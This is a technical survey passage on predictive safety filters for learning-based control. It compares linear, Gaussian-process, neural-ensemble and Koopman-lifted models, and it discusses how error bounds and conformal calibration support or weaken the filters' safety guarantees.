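Calculating $\Sigma_k$ is harder than for a one-step model. A five-step segment that starts at time 10 shares four of its five disturbances with the segment that starts at time 11, so their errors are correlated. In the system $x' = 0.9x + w$, treating the segments as independent would understate the variance of the five-step coefficient by a factor of four. Köhler and colleagues correct for the correlation, but the correction depends on the unknown system, so the engineer has to estimate both together. Segments that do not overlap avoid this correlation but make less use of the recording.

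### Why the next plan may fail the check

Recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now it will have one at every later step, is usually proved by reusing the rest of the previous plan. With direct predictors, this argument can fail even if the system behaves as predicted.

Suppose the state must stay below 1 and the true system multiplies it by 1.1 at each step. The fitted coefficients are 1.12 for one step and 1.2 for two, and each prediction has an error bound of 0.03. From a state of 0.8 with no action, the filter predicts 0.90 after one step and 0.96 after two. Adding the error bound gives at most 0.93 and 0.99, so the plan passes. One step later the state is 0.88, which is below the predicted maximum of 0.93. The filter now uses its one-step predictor for the second step, which it previously checked with the two-step predictor. It predicts 0.986,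 or 1.016 with the error bound added, and rejects the rest of the plan, even though the true state would have been 0.968.

The old two-step bound still guaranteed that the old plan was safe. The new check could not confirm this because the two predictors disagree, and applying the one-step coefficient twice gives 1.25 instead of 1.2. The filter may find another action that passes, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

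Terzi and colleagues restore the guarantee by planning less often. In their 2021 simulation, the controller chooses 10 inputs at once and applies them all before planning again. A 10-step predictor then serves as a one-step model on the slower timescale, so the usual tube argument applies. The output had to stay within 10 of zero. Their earlier method, from *Learning-based predictive control for linear systems* (2018), kept the planned output within 7.7 of zero at every step. The new method's limit ranged from 7.4 to 9.3, depending on the step, with an average of 8.6. This reduced the average margin by more than a third, although the limit for the second step became slightly tighter.

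This solution is awkward for a safety filter because the agent would have to commit to 10 actions at a time, and neither the agent nor the filter could react to a gust of wind until the tenth was over. Köhler and colleagues list other remedies, such as shortening the horizon as the plan proceeds, or keeping the old bounds and combining them with the new ones. In the example above, a filter that kept the old two-step bound could rule out a next state above 0.99. Falling back on the last stored plan, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does, would also work there.

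State-space models remain the easier route to this kind of guarantee. In *From Data to Predictive Control*, Balim et al. (2024) prove for linear systems with random noise and partial measurements that their control problem remains solvable and that each limit holds with its stated probability at every step. Their proof reuses the previous plan for an error-free nominal state. Direct predictors have also been used with probabilistic limits. Somalwar and colleagues count another 2024 paper by Balim, Carron, Zeilinger and Köhler, on satisfying such limits with fitted multi-step predictors, among the successful applications in MPC.

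Direct predictors allow smaller margins for a single plan, but the changes needed to keep later plans feasible can cancel that advantage. Köhler and colleagues do not predict which approach performs better in operation.

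## Whether a linear model is accurate enough for a nonlinear system

Direct predictors avoid feeding errors back into the model, but they are still linear, while most robots have nonlinear dynamics. Critics of linear filters argue that a strongly nonlinear system needs an error bound so large that the filter blocks most useful actions. They prefer Gaussian processes or neural networks, which can represent nonlinear dynamics but make the safety check slower and its guarantee harder to prove. Defenders of linear models answer that a change of coordinates makes many nonlinear systems nearly linear.

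### How large the error becomes

In a pendulum, the error of a linear model grows quickly with the range of motion. Gravity changes the pendulum's velocity in proportion to the sine of its angle. Within 0.4 radians of upright, the best straight line differs from the sine by at most 0.003, but over a full turn it differs by up to 0.68. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, a linear model fitted over the full turn can mispredict the velocity by 0.17 per step, while a motor with a torque limit of 2 can change the velocity by only 0.3 per step. Over 20 steps, or one second, errors of this size could shift the predicted angle by at least 1.6 radians, about a quarter of a turn.

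Contacts are harder to model accurately. Suppose a ball hits the floor at a speed of 1 and rebounds at 0.8. If the ball starts a time step just above the floor, its velocity at the end of the step is about $-1$ if it hasn't reached the floor and 0.8 if it has bounced. The starting states for these two outcomes can be almost identical, so any model whose predictions vary continuously, including an ordinary neural network, must be wrong by at least about 0.9 for one of them. Saturation, where commands beyond a motor's limit have no further effect, is easier to handle because the filter can keep its planned actions within that limit.

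Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, tested how much is lost in practice by using a linear model. Before each of the agent's actions, their shield checks whether a backup controller could still bring the system safely to rest afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. They compared two versions of the backup controller, one that plans with the system's full equations and one that plans with a linear approximation around a single point.

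Both versions kept all three simulated systems safe in every run. On the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, the nonlinear backup could recover from more combinations of angle and angular velocity, so it took over less often and the agent reached its goal more often. The nonlinear backup also did better with a particle that steers like a car around obstacles. It did no better with a particle that can accelerate in any direction, because that system's dynamics are exactly linear.

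These results support the critics' prediction that a linear filter will be too strict, but not the stronger claim that it will be unsafe. The comparison also put the linear filter at a disadvantage by tying its approximation to a single point. A filter that computes a new approximation around each state, as SPICE does, would have smaller errors. Li and Bastani gave both controllers the true equations, so the test does not show how models fitted to data would compare.

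The safety result has limits. Li and Bastani saw no failures in 150 runs (50 scenarios with three random seeds each), which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. They estimate the tube around the backup's path by fitting boxes to 1,500 simulated trajectories. For four state variables, their formula guarantees with 99% confidence that each box contains about 84% of the possible states at its step. However, the formula uses $n$ as the VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of boxes in $n$ dimensions, when the correct value is $2n$. Correcting this lowers the 84% to 80%. To save time, they computed the boxes from one starting state and reused them everywhere, which removes the formal guarantee.

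### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome at a new input by comparing it with recorded inputs, and it also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use one to correct a rough physical model. The next state is the physical model's prediction plus an unknown error $g(z)$, where $z$ is the state and action together. For each state variable, the estimate of $g(z)$ and its variance are

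$$\mu(z) = s_z^\top (S + \eta^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = s(z,z) - s_z^\top (S + \eta^2 I)^{-1} s_z.$$

Here $y$ lists the recorded errors of the physical model. The function $s$ measures how similar two inputs are. The matrix $S$ contains its values for all pairs of recorded inputs, and the vector $s_z$ contains its values for $z$ paired with each recorded input. The measurement noise has variance $\eta^2$.

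Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 before any data, similarity falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$ with distance $d$, and there is one noiseless measurement. The uncertainty is then 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 from the measurement and 0.099 at a distance of 2. This filter therefore needs a wide margin only where data are missing, whereas a linear filter with a single $\varepsilon$ needs a margin everywhere that covers its largest error.

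Koller and colleagues enclose the possible states at each future step in an ellipsoid. All the ellipsoids must stay within the limits, and the last must lie in a region where a known controller can take over. The ellipsoids still grow over the horizon, so the Gaussian process does not stop errors from compounding, but it makes the initial errors smaller and lets the filter avoid states where errors would be large.

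The planner optimizes two trajectories that begin with the same action. It uses the first to plan the task with an approximate forecast of the uncertainty, and the second to show that the system could still return to the safe region after that action. The agent can therefore pursue distant goals without a strict safety calculation for the whole route.

The method guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the system never breaks a limit during its entire operating time. This is much stronger than the separate guarantee for each step that probabilistic tubes provide. However, the method requires a bound on the complexity of $g$, which cannot be obtained directly from the data, and a safe controller for collecting the first measurements.

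The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix $S$, which has one row and one column per measurement. With 65,536 measurements, it would have 4.3 billion entries and take up about 34 gigabytes in double precision. Inverting it exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Koller and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum and a cart-pole, which need far less data than a walking robot. Approximations that use fewer points can reduce the time and memory needed, but a filter would have to include their error in its margin.

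### Short predictions and penalties

Many reinforcement learning methods limit the growth of prediction error by keeping predictions short. In MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent trains mostly on artificial data from a neural model. Each predicted trajectory starts at a recorded state and lasts only a few steps.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, give a bound that explains why this helps. It limits how much better a policy can look in the model than it is in reality. If the predicted and true distributions differ by at most $m$ in total variation at every step, the bound is proportional to

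$$m\,\big(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots + H\gamma^{H-1}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the value is $15m$ for 5 steps and $1{,}275m$ for 50. Short predictions keep it small, but they can make the agent short-sighted.

A safety filter's predictions can't be shortened as much, as the braking car showed. The penalties used by Thomas and colleagues make the agent itself more cautious, but only about dangers the model predicts within its horizon. If the model misses a danger, the agent receives no penalty, and there is no filter to block the action.

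The bound also suggests reducing $m$ by using the model only where it is accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this with a probabilistic ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on different resamplings of the same data. Each network predicts an average next state and the amount of noise around it. The networks' predictions tend to agree near their training data and differ elsewhere. These differences can therefore indicate where the model is unreliable, whereas noise remains even when all the predictions agree.

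The Infoprop method ends a prediction as soon as it enters a region with too much disagreement. It also adds up the uncertainty from every step and stops when the total becomes too large, since many small errors can be as harmful as one large one. Within the trusted region, it estimates the real system's noise and leaves the disagreement out of the predicted distribution. A common alternative picks one network at random for every step, which exaggerates the spread of outcomes over long horizons. For a safety filter, however, overestimating the spread is usually less dangerous than underestimating it.

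Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a one-wheeled robot trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed a nonlinear MPC controller in a race after 11 minutes of real driving. The race shows that an ensemble can be accurate enough for control on real hardware, but it did not test a safety filter. They also describe a learned filter, Dyna-SAuR, which gives no formal guarantee but had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that limit expected cost.

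### Ensembles inside a safety filter

In 2024, Gronauer and colleagues put an ensemble of neural networks into a predictive safety filter called XMPSC. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, object that XMPSC can plan through regions where the ensemble is unreliable, so a route can appear safe only because the predictions are wrong. Their filter, UPSi, requires every plan to stay in regions where the networks' predictions agree.

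For a single state variable, let $\bar\Sigma$ be the estimated variance of the noise and $\hat\Sigma$ the variance of the networks' average predictions. UPSi accepts a state and action only if

$$\frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma} \ge \xi.$$

With $\xi = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the disagreement can be at most a third of that of the noise. The threshold is easy to set because the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not limit the error in absolute terms. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, the disagreement can have a standard deviation of up to 0.001, and if the noise has 0.3, the limit rises to 0.1. The networks' predictions can also agree and still be wrong, for example if none of the networks is given a measurement of the road's slope.

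UPSi encloses the possible states in a tube of ellipsoids. At each step it linearizes the networks around the planned state and adds a bound on the error that this causes. For one state variable and noise of constant size, the ellipsoid's radius $r$ follows

$$r_{j+1} = |F|\,r_j + r_w + \frac{\ell}{2}\,(1+|K|)^2\,r_j^2.$$

$F$ is the factor by which the model with feedback multiplies a small deviation, $K$ is the feedback gain, $r_w$ bounds the noise, and $\ell$ limits how fast the slope of the dynamics can change. The first two terms are the same as for a linear model.

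The squared term has little effect while the tube is narrow. With $F = 1.1$, no feedback, $r_w = 0.01$ and $\ell = 1$, the radius is 0.20 after 10 steps and about 71 after 20, compared with 0.16 and 0.57 for a linear system. If feedback with $K = -0.6$ reduces $F$ to 0.5, the radius never exceeds 0.021. Feedback can therefore matter even more with a nonlinear model than with a linear one.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state if the networks have no bias in the trusted region and do not underestimate the noise. In a cart-pole test, the tube contained 100,000 simulated trajectories. For that test they used feedback and assumed they knew the noise bound and the constants that limit the dynamics' curvature. Their proof that a new plan always exists also assumes that each new tube fits inside the previous one.

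The version tested during reinforcement learning is simpler and lacks these guarantees. It omits the linearization error and the feedback, and it can break constraints at a high penalty. If it finds no plan, it follows the last stored one, and when that runs out, it lets the agent's own action through unchecked. Ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest value across eight random seeds.

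| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Initial data points | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Horizon in steps | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Predicted distribution inside the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions that UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
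| UPSi computing time per step | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi had fewer violations than XMPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and its agents earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. This is good evidence that checking the networks' agreement helps, but weaker evidence for the tube, which covered only 40% of the predicted distribution for the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose that value and the other settings by searching for ones that gave good results. Someone using the filter on a new robot would have to find suitable settings before the robot could explore safely.

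The drone filter changed at least 81% of the agent's actions, although many of the changes may have been small. It also took at least 10 seconds per step, which is far too slow for real flight. Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow optimization as a main limitation.

### A filter without an explicit model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the quadratic program but do not fit a dynamics model. In a filter with a linear model, the constraints on the planned actions $\bar{u}$ always have the form

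$$M\bar{u} + Wx_0 + b \ge 0.$$

Normally the filter calculates $M$ and $W$ from powers of $A$. Yin and colleagues instead treat all the coefficients as free and train them by reinforcement learning, which penalizes violations and large changes to the proposed actions. Like direct prediction, this avoids compounding errors, but the coefficients only have to produce safe actions, not predict any state correctly.

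For the cart-pole, the filter has 270 coefficients and runs a fixed number of solver steps, with about ten being enough. This takes 60,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional filter. In the hardest balancing test, 85% of time steps broke a limit without a filter, 9.6% did with a neural network trained for the same purpose, and none did with this filter. The conventional filter, which used a linearized model, could not find a solution.

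That failure may not be evidence against linear models, because the conventional filter also failed on a simple system whose dynamics are exactly linear. In these tests, the disturbance affected only the proposed action, before it reached the filter. With an exact model and a suitable terminal set, a filter that starts with a plan should always find another, whatever action the agent proposes. The conventional filter may therefore have lacked an effective terminal set, and a stored backup plan might have prevented the failure. In a linear model of four connected water tanks, the conventional filter never failed. With the noisiest controller, its total squared change to the actions was 9, compared with 25 for the learned filter.

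The term "model-free" fits the trained filter better than its training, which usually relies on a model. The filter learns from violations, so it has to be trained where they do no harm, usually in a simulator. Yin and colleagues also offer a certificate that the trained filter will always keep the system safe, but it assumes linear dynamics, requires the true $A$ and $B$, and applies only if the solver runs until it converges. Verifying the certificate requires solving a nonconvex problem or finding a good enough bound on its solution. In the reported tests, Yin and colleagues count violations in three small simulated systems but do not compute the certificate.

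### Making the dynamics linear

Koopman operator theory, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, is the basis for the lifted states that let engineers keep a linear filter. The difficulty lies in choosing functions of the state that evolve almost linearly. The two-variable system from the tests of direct prediction shows the idea. Without noise, it follows

$$p' = 0.9p, \qquad q' = 0.9\,(q - p^2).$$

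No linear function of $p$ can reproduce $p^2$, which is the same for $p = 1$ and $p = -1$. But if $s = p^2$ becomes a third coordinate, its next value is $(0.9p)^2 = 0.81s$, and the whole system is linear:

$$\begin{bmatrix} p' \\ q' \\ s' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p \\ q \\ s \end{bmatrix}.$$

Starting from $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, both versions give $q = -0.9$ after one step and $-1.539$ after two. If an action were added to $q$, the model would still be exactly linear and the filter's quadratic program would stay convex.

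If the action is added to $p$ instead, the square becomes

$$s' = (0.9p + u)^2 = 0.81s + 1.8pu + u^2.$$

The last two terms do not fit the form $Ax + Bu + c$. Noise in $p$ has the same effect. Noise of at most 0.01 can change $s$ by about 0.018 when $p = 1$ but by 0.18 when $p = 10$.

Most systems do not have an exact lifted model of finite size even without actions or noise. Consider $x' = 0.9x - 0.1x^2$. Adding $x^2$ as a coordinate does not complete the model, because

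$$(x^2)' = 0.81x^2 - 0.18x^3 + 0.01x^4.$$

The model must now also include $x^3$ and $x^4$, and their next values contain powers up to $x^8$. The list never ends, so the engineer has to cut it off and accept an error. If the model keeps only $x$ and $x^2$, its prediction of the next $x^2$ is off by 0.0002 at $x = 0.1$ and by 0.022 at $x = 0.5$. Starting from 0.5, it predicts 0.425 for $x$ and 0.2025 for $x^2$, but the square of 0.425 is 0.181. No real state matches this lifted state, and the next prediction of $x$ is off by 0.002.

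A least-squares fit would usually choose better coefficients than dropping terms would. The fit has the same closed form as for an ordinary linear model, but each extra function adds a coefficient to every row and increases the number of transitions needed. The engineer also has to choose good functions. Zinage and Bakolas (2022) point out in *Neural Koopman Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* that a given set of functions is not guaranteed to produce an accurate model.

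### From the lifted state back to the real one

Safety limits apply to the real state, so an error bound for the lifted state is not enough by itself. Suppose the matrix $C$ recovers the real state from the lifted one with an error of at most $\rho$ for the limit $g^\top x \le h_i$. If each lifted coordinate has a one-step error of at most $\varepsilon$, the margin after $H$ steps is

$$\rho + \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \|g^\top C A^k\|_1.$$

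In the two-variable example, $\rho$ is zero because $p$ and $q$ are coordinates. For a limit on $q$ after five steps, errors in $q$ contribute $4.1\varepsilon$ and errors in $s$ contribute $6.7\varepsilon$. The extra coordinate makes the model exact without noise, but it adds a source of error. If noise changes $p$ and $q$ by at most 0.01 per step and $p$ stays between $-1$ and 1, the margin is 0.16, and errors in $s$ account for three quarters of it.

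When a neural network chooses the lifted coordinates, the real state may not be among them. An engineer who measures only the error in the lifted coordinates could then badly underestimate the error in the real state. For example, if the only coordinate is $z = x^3$, an error of 0.001 in $z$ shifts $x$ from 0 to 0.1, but near $x = 1$ the same error shifts $x$ by only about 0.0003.

### Lifted safety filters from 2022 to 2026

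Zinage and Bakolas train neural networks to find the lifted coordinates and a control barrier function together. A solver then searches for states that violate the barrier conditions, and the method adds them to the training data until the solver finds no more. This is a stronger check than testing random states. Zinage and Bakolas extend the result to the real system by adding a margin for the model error, which requires a known bound on how fast the real dynamics can change.

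Zinage and Bakolas use a bilinear lifted model, which includes products of the action and the lifted state, such as $pu$. The current lifted state is known, so a one-step condition is still linear in the action and the filter can solve a quadratic program. Two steps ahead, the prediction contains products of two unknown actions, and the problem is no longer convex. The bilinear model represents the effect of actions more accurately than a linear model but loses the linear model's main advantage for multi-step filters. They tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to avoid a collision.

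Liu and colleagues predict several steps ahead with a linear lifted model, and they include the barrier function in the state before lifting it. For a round obstacle, the barrier function could be the squared distance from its center minus the squared radius, which is quadratic in the robot's position. Including it in the state makes it a linear function of the lifted state, so the constraint fits into a quadratic program. But the filter then checks the fitted model's estimate of the barrier function, and a positive estimate does not guarantee that the robot is outside the obstacle unless the constraint includes a margin for the model's error.

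Slack variables can weaken the guarantee further, depending on how they enter the condition. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the barrier function's values now and at the next step. An earlier method that Liu and colleagues build on replaces $d_1 \ge \lambda d_0$ with $d_1 \ge \omega\lambda d_0$, where the optimizer chooses $\omega \ge 0$. If $d_0$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the strict condition requires $d_1$ to be at least 0.09. Setting $\omega$ to zero lowers that minimum to 0, so the system no longer has to approach the limit slowly but is still not allowed to cross it.

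At later steps, both $\omega$ and the barrier value are unknown, so their product makes the problem nonconvex. Subtracting a slack variable keeps the condition linear, but a slack of 0.1 would allow $d_1$ to be $-0.01$, which is inside the obstacle. A high penalty on the slack makes this unlikely if a safe plan exists, but it can still happen if there is no safe plan. Liu and colleagues designed a different relaxation that also keeps the constraints linear.

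The extra coordinates may also help explain why lifting did not consistently make RAMPS safer, because RAMPS uses a single error bound that has to cover all of them.

### Speed, data and guarantees

The table compares the filters by what their tests and proofs cover. The tasks and hardware differ, so the computing times show only the order of magnitude.

| Filter | Data or prior knowledge | Computing per step | Largest test system | Guarantee |
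|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMPS, linear or lifted model | Varied transitions, at least one more than the number of state and action variables | Under 0.5 ms on average | 348 state variables | Each successful check covers its whole plan if the error bound is correct, but a later check may fail |
| Koller and colleagues, Gaussian process | Rough physical model, safe controller and complexity bound | Grows with the number of measurements | Cart-pole | Whole operating time, with a stated probability |
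| UPSi, neural ensemble | Safe controller and 8,192 to 65,536 initial data points | 0.04 to 26 s | 12 state variables | Full version only, within the trusted region |
| Yin and colleagues, learned constraints | Training in which violations can occur | About 20,000 to 60,000 operations | 4 state variables | Only for known linear systems, after a separate proof |
| Li and Bastani, nonlinear backup | True equations and noise distribution | Too slow for production, by their own account | 4 state variables | High probability at each step, lost in the faster version |

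A linear or lifted model is the only option in the table that has run fast enough for systems with dozens of state variables that need a decision every few milliseconds. The model's error bound still has to be small enough to allow useful actions. A nonlinear filter is easier to justify for a small system with large angles and a slow control loop, such as a pendulum that has to swing up.

The two approaches overlap, because UPSi linearizes its networks at every planned state, much as SPICE linearizes its own model at the current state. Both can use a nonlinear model and still do much of the safety calculation with matrices. Neither solves the problem of contacts, because the proofs for Gaussian processes and for UPSi assume that the dynamics change smoothly, or at least continuously, with the state. A robot violates that assumption when its foot may or may not touch the ground within the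 next step.

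## What the safety guarantees assume

The filters described so far can guarantee safety only if the model's error stays within its bound and, at every step, the filter either finds a safe plan or has a safe action ready. These conditions conflict because a larger error bound is more likely to hold but lets fewer plans pass the check.

### Known and estimated error bounds

Sometimes an engineer knows an error bound before collecting any data. For example, if no road in the area is steep enough to add more than 0.01 to the car's velocity per step, that bound on the slope's effect holds on every trip. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume a known set that contains every possible disturbance, and the resulting guarantee has no time limit. But for most learned models, nobody knows such a set.

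RAMPS estimates ε from held-out data. As with the bounds of Terzi and colleagues, a finite sample usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose the car hits a pothole once in 10,000 steps on average. A validation set of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no pothole, and the engineer cannot tell from the data that anything is missing. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, likewise object that estimated bounds are often heuristic and too low. An estimate can support at most a guarantee with a stated probability.

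### RAMPS's guarantee in numbers

Ambadkar and colleagues give such a guarantee in their Theorem 2. Take $N$ independent one-step errors, choose a fraction $q$, and let ε be the $\lceil qN \rceil$-th smallest error. The probability that a new error exceeds ε is then at most

$$\delta = 1 - q + \frac{1}{(2N)^{1/3}} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 2^{1/3} N^{2/3}}.$$

A corollary extends this to $K$ steps of operation. If the filter finds a plan at every step, the system stays safe throughout with probability at least $1 - K\delta$. This bound comes from adding up the failure probabilities of the individual steps.

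With the 99th percentile and a million samples, δ is $0.01 + 0.0079 + 0.00002$, or about 1.8%. The guarantee is therefore about 10% for 50 steps and 1% for 55. From 56 steps on, $1 - K\delta$ is negative and the guarantee is empty. The paper's main text describes ε as the largest validation error instead of the 99th percentile. Under that definition, $q = 1$ and the guarantee becomes empty at 126 steps.

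A 95% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a δ of at most 0.00005. The second term alone then requires about $4 \times 10^{12}$ samples, even as $q$ tends to 1. At 20 steps per second, collecting them would take more than 6,000 years.

These figures reflect a weak proof and don't show that the filter fails often. The proof is easy to improve in part. A new independent error is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 990,000th smallest of a million is 1.0001%, not 1.8%. This correction alone raises the guarantee for 50 steps from 10% to 50%. Adding up failure chances also slightly overstates the risk, since several large errors can occur in the same run. If errors are independent and each has a 1% chance of exceeding ε, 50 steps pass without a large error 61% of the time.

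An error above ε rarely causes a violation, because it has to push the system towards a limit that the system has almost reached. If ε is the 99th percentile of the prediction error, about ten errors in 1,000 steps will exceed it, but they will not push a car in the middle of its lane off the road. A proof that requires every error to stay below ε still cannot cover long runs, however many samples the engineer collects.

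The assumption of independent samples is a more serious problem. A million transitions from 100 trips contain only 100 examples of how a load affects the car, so the effective sample size can be far smaller than $N$.

### Calibrating the error of a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction avoids this problem by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest error. The engineer records $k$ independent trajectories, sorts their scores, and uses the $\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$-th smallest as the error bound. This bound covers a new trajectory with probability $1-\delta$, again because the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

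The trajectories have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Errors within one trajectory can depend on each other in any way, as *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) points out. A trajectory counts as one failure however many times its error exceeds the bound, so there are no per-step failure probabilities to add up.

For 95% coverage, 19 trajectories are enough, and the bound is the largest of their 19 scores. If each trajectory has 1,000 steps, these 19,000 transitions support the same 95% guarantee for which Theorem 2 requires $4 \times 10^{12}$ transitions. However, the bound is larger. For normally distributed errors, the largest of 19,000 is about 4 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for the 99th percentile, so the filter's margin would be about 1.6 times as wide.

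The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 19 trajectories the engineer might have recorded. About one set in seven gives a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new trajectories. Coverage varies less from set to set when each set contains more trajectories.

The same idea works for predictions several steps ahead. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) calibrates each prediction step separately and divides the permitted failure probability among them. For 20 steps and 95% overall, each step then needs 99.75%, which takes at least 399 trajectories. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, replace the separate scores with one:

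$$R = \max(\alpha_1 R_1, \dots, \alpha_T R_T).$$

Let $R_t$ be the prediction error $t$ steps ahead, $\alpha_t$ its weight, and $R$ the largest of the weighted errors $\alpha_t R_t$. If $R$ is at most $C$, the error at step $t$ is at most $C/\alpha_t$. With equal weights, the large errors at distant steps would set the bound for the first step too. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore choose the weights that give the smallest bound on one set of trajectories, then calibrate $C$ on another. Using the same set for both would make the values of $R$ in that set look smaller than those for new trajectories.

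Two simulations tested the method with a target of 95% coverage, one predicting pedestrians 20 steps ahead and the other a fighter jet's altitude 25 steps ahead. The method covered 95.6% and 95.3% of new trajectories on average, whereas separate calibration used larger regions and covered 99.5% and 99.3%. In both tests, however, the predictions did not influence how the pedestrians or the jet moved. A safety filter uses its predictions to choose actions, so its margin affects the trajectories it must predict.

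### Errors under one policy and the next

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state $x$ must not fall below 0. Its true rate of change is $-(1+x)u$, but the model predicts $u$. During calibration, every trajectory starts between 0 and 1, and the controller always applies $u = -0.3$. The state rises, so every trajectory is safe. The 90th percentile of the largest error per trajectory is 1.34.

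A filter with this margin requires the predicted rate to be at least $1.34 - 0.5x$. At the start it therefore outputs an action between 0.84 and 1.34. The model predicts that this action will raise the state, but the state falls and crosses zero from every starting point. The model's error is now at least 2.5, nearly twice the margin.

The example is extreme because the model gets the direction of the action's effect wrong, and a few varied actions would have revealed this. Milder versions are probably common, such as when an agent learns to drive faster and air drag makes its linear model less accurate. RAMPS re-estimates ε as the agent trains, but each new estimate is based on errors made under earlier policies.

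The simplest remedy is to stop changing the policy and test it together with its filter. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a controller that has a built-in safety switch, using trajectories generated by that same controller. This suits a finished policy, but during training the certificate would no longer apply after the next policy update.

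Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how far the controller can change between calibrations. Let $r_j$ be the present margin and $q_j$ the error bound calibrated on trajectories recorded with that margin. The next margin is the smallest $r$ that satisfies

$$r \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r - r_j|,$$

where κ limits how much the largest error can grow per unit of change in the margin. Suppose $r_j$ is 0.10 and κ is 0.2. If the new data give a $q_j$ of 0.06, the margin can fall only to 0.067. If they give 0.12, it has to rise to 0.125. The extra amount covers the errors that the new controller could cause.

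This repair also requires prior knowledge of the system, because calculating κ takes limits on how fast the real dynamics can vary. The engineer must know these limits in advance or estimate them from data and accept lower confidence. κ can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. If it reaches 1 and the current margin is too small, no larger margin satisfies the rule. Each update also needs new trajectories, at least 150 for 90% safety with 95% confidence. The rule covers only changes in the margin, whereas a learning agent also changes the actions it proposes. The general version of the theorem allows for this, but it adds a term for the largest difference between the old and new controllers' actions.

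*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* applies the same approach when a robot's surroundings react to its policy.

### Bounds that adapt to changing data

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeable data and corrects the bound during operation. At step $k$ the method uses an error bound that past errors exceeded with frequency $p_k$, then updates

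$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta(\alpha - m_k).$$

Here α is the target failure rate, η is a step size, and $m_k$ is 1 if the new error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. The bound therefore widens after an error exceeds it and narrows slightly after one that does not. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses this kind of adaptive update for a learning agent.

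Adding up the updates over $K$ steps gives an average miss rate of

$$\alpha + \frac{p_1 - p_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

While $p_k$ is below zero, the bound is infinite and no miss can occur, so $p_k$ never falls far below zero. With $\alpha = p_1 = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, at most 5.6% of 1,000 steps can be misses, no matter how the data change.

But all of those misses could happen on the one icy stretch where they matter. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call their guarantee soft because it limits only the long-run rate at which their filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong. In simulations, their filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed switching threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data.

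A sudden change can also make an adaptive filter reject every plan. With the numbers above, six misses in a row push $p_k$ below zero, which makes the margin infinite, so no plan can pass the check.

The error of a prediction can be measured only when the predicted step arrives. For predictions 20 steps ahead, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) therefore updates the bound with errors from predictions made 20 steps earlier. It has to assume that those errors have the same distribution as the errors of current predictions.

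Other researchers choose or weight the calibration data to resemble the conditions of use. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives each recorded error a weight and uses the resulting bounds in system level synthesis. The coverage can fall short by up to the weighted sum of the total variation distances between the recorded and new error distributions. In practice, nobody knows these distances exactly. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on independent samples from the distribution of states that the system settles into. This fits a machine in steady operation better than an agent whose policy keeps changing. For predictions several steps ahead, they propagate the one-step bound with a Lipschitz constant, so the margin again grows geometrically.

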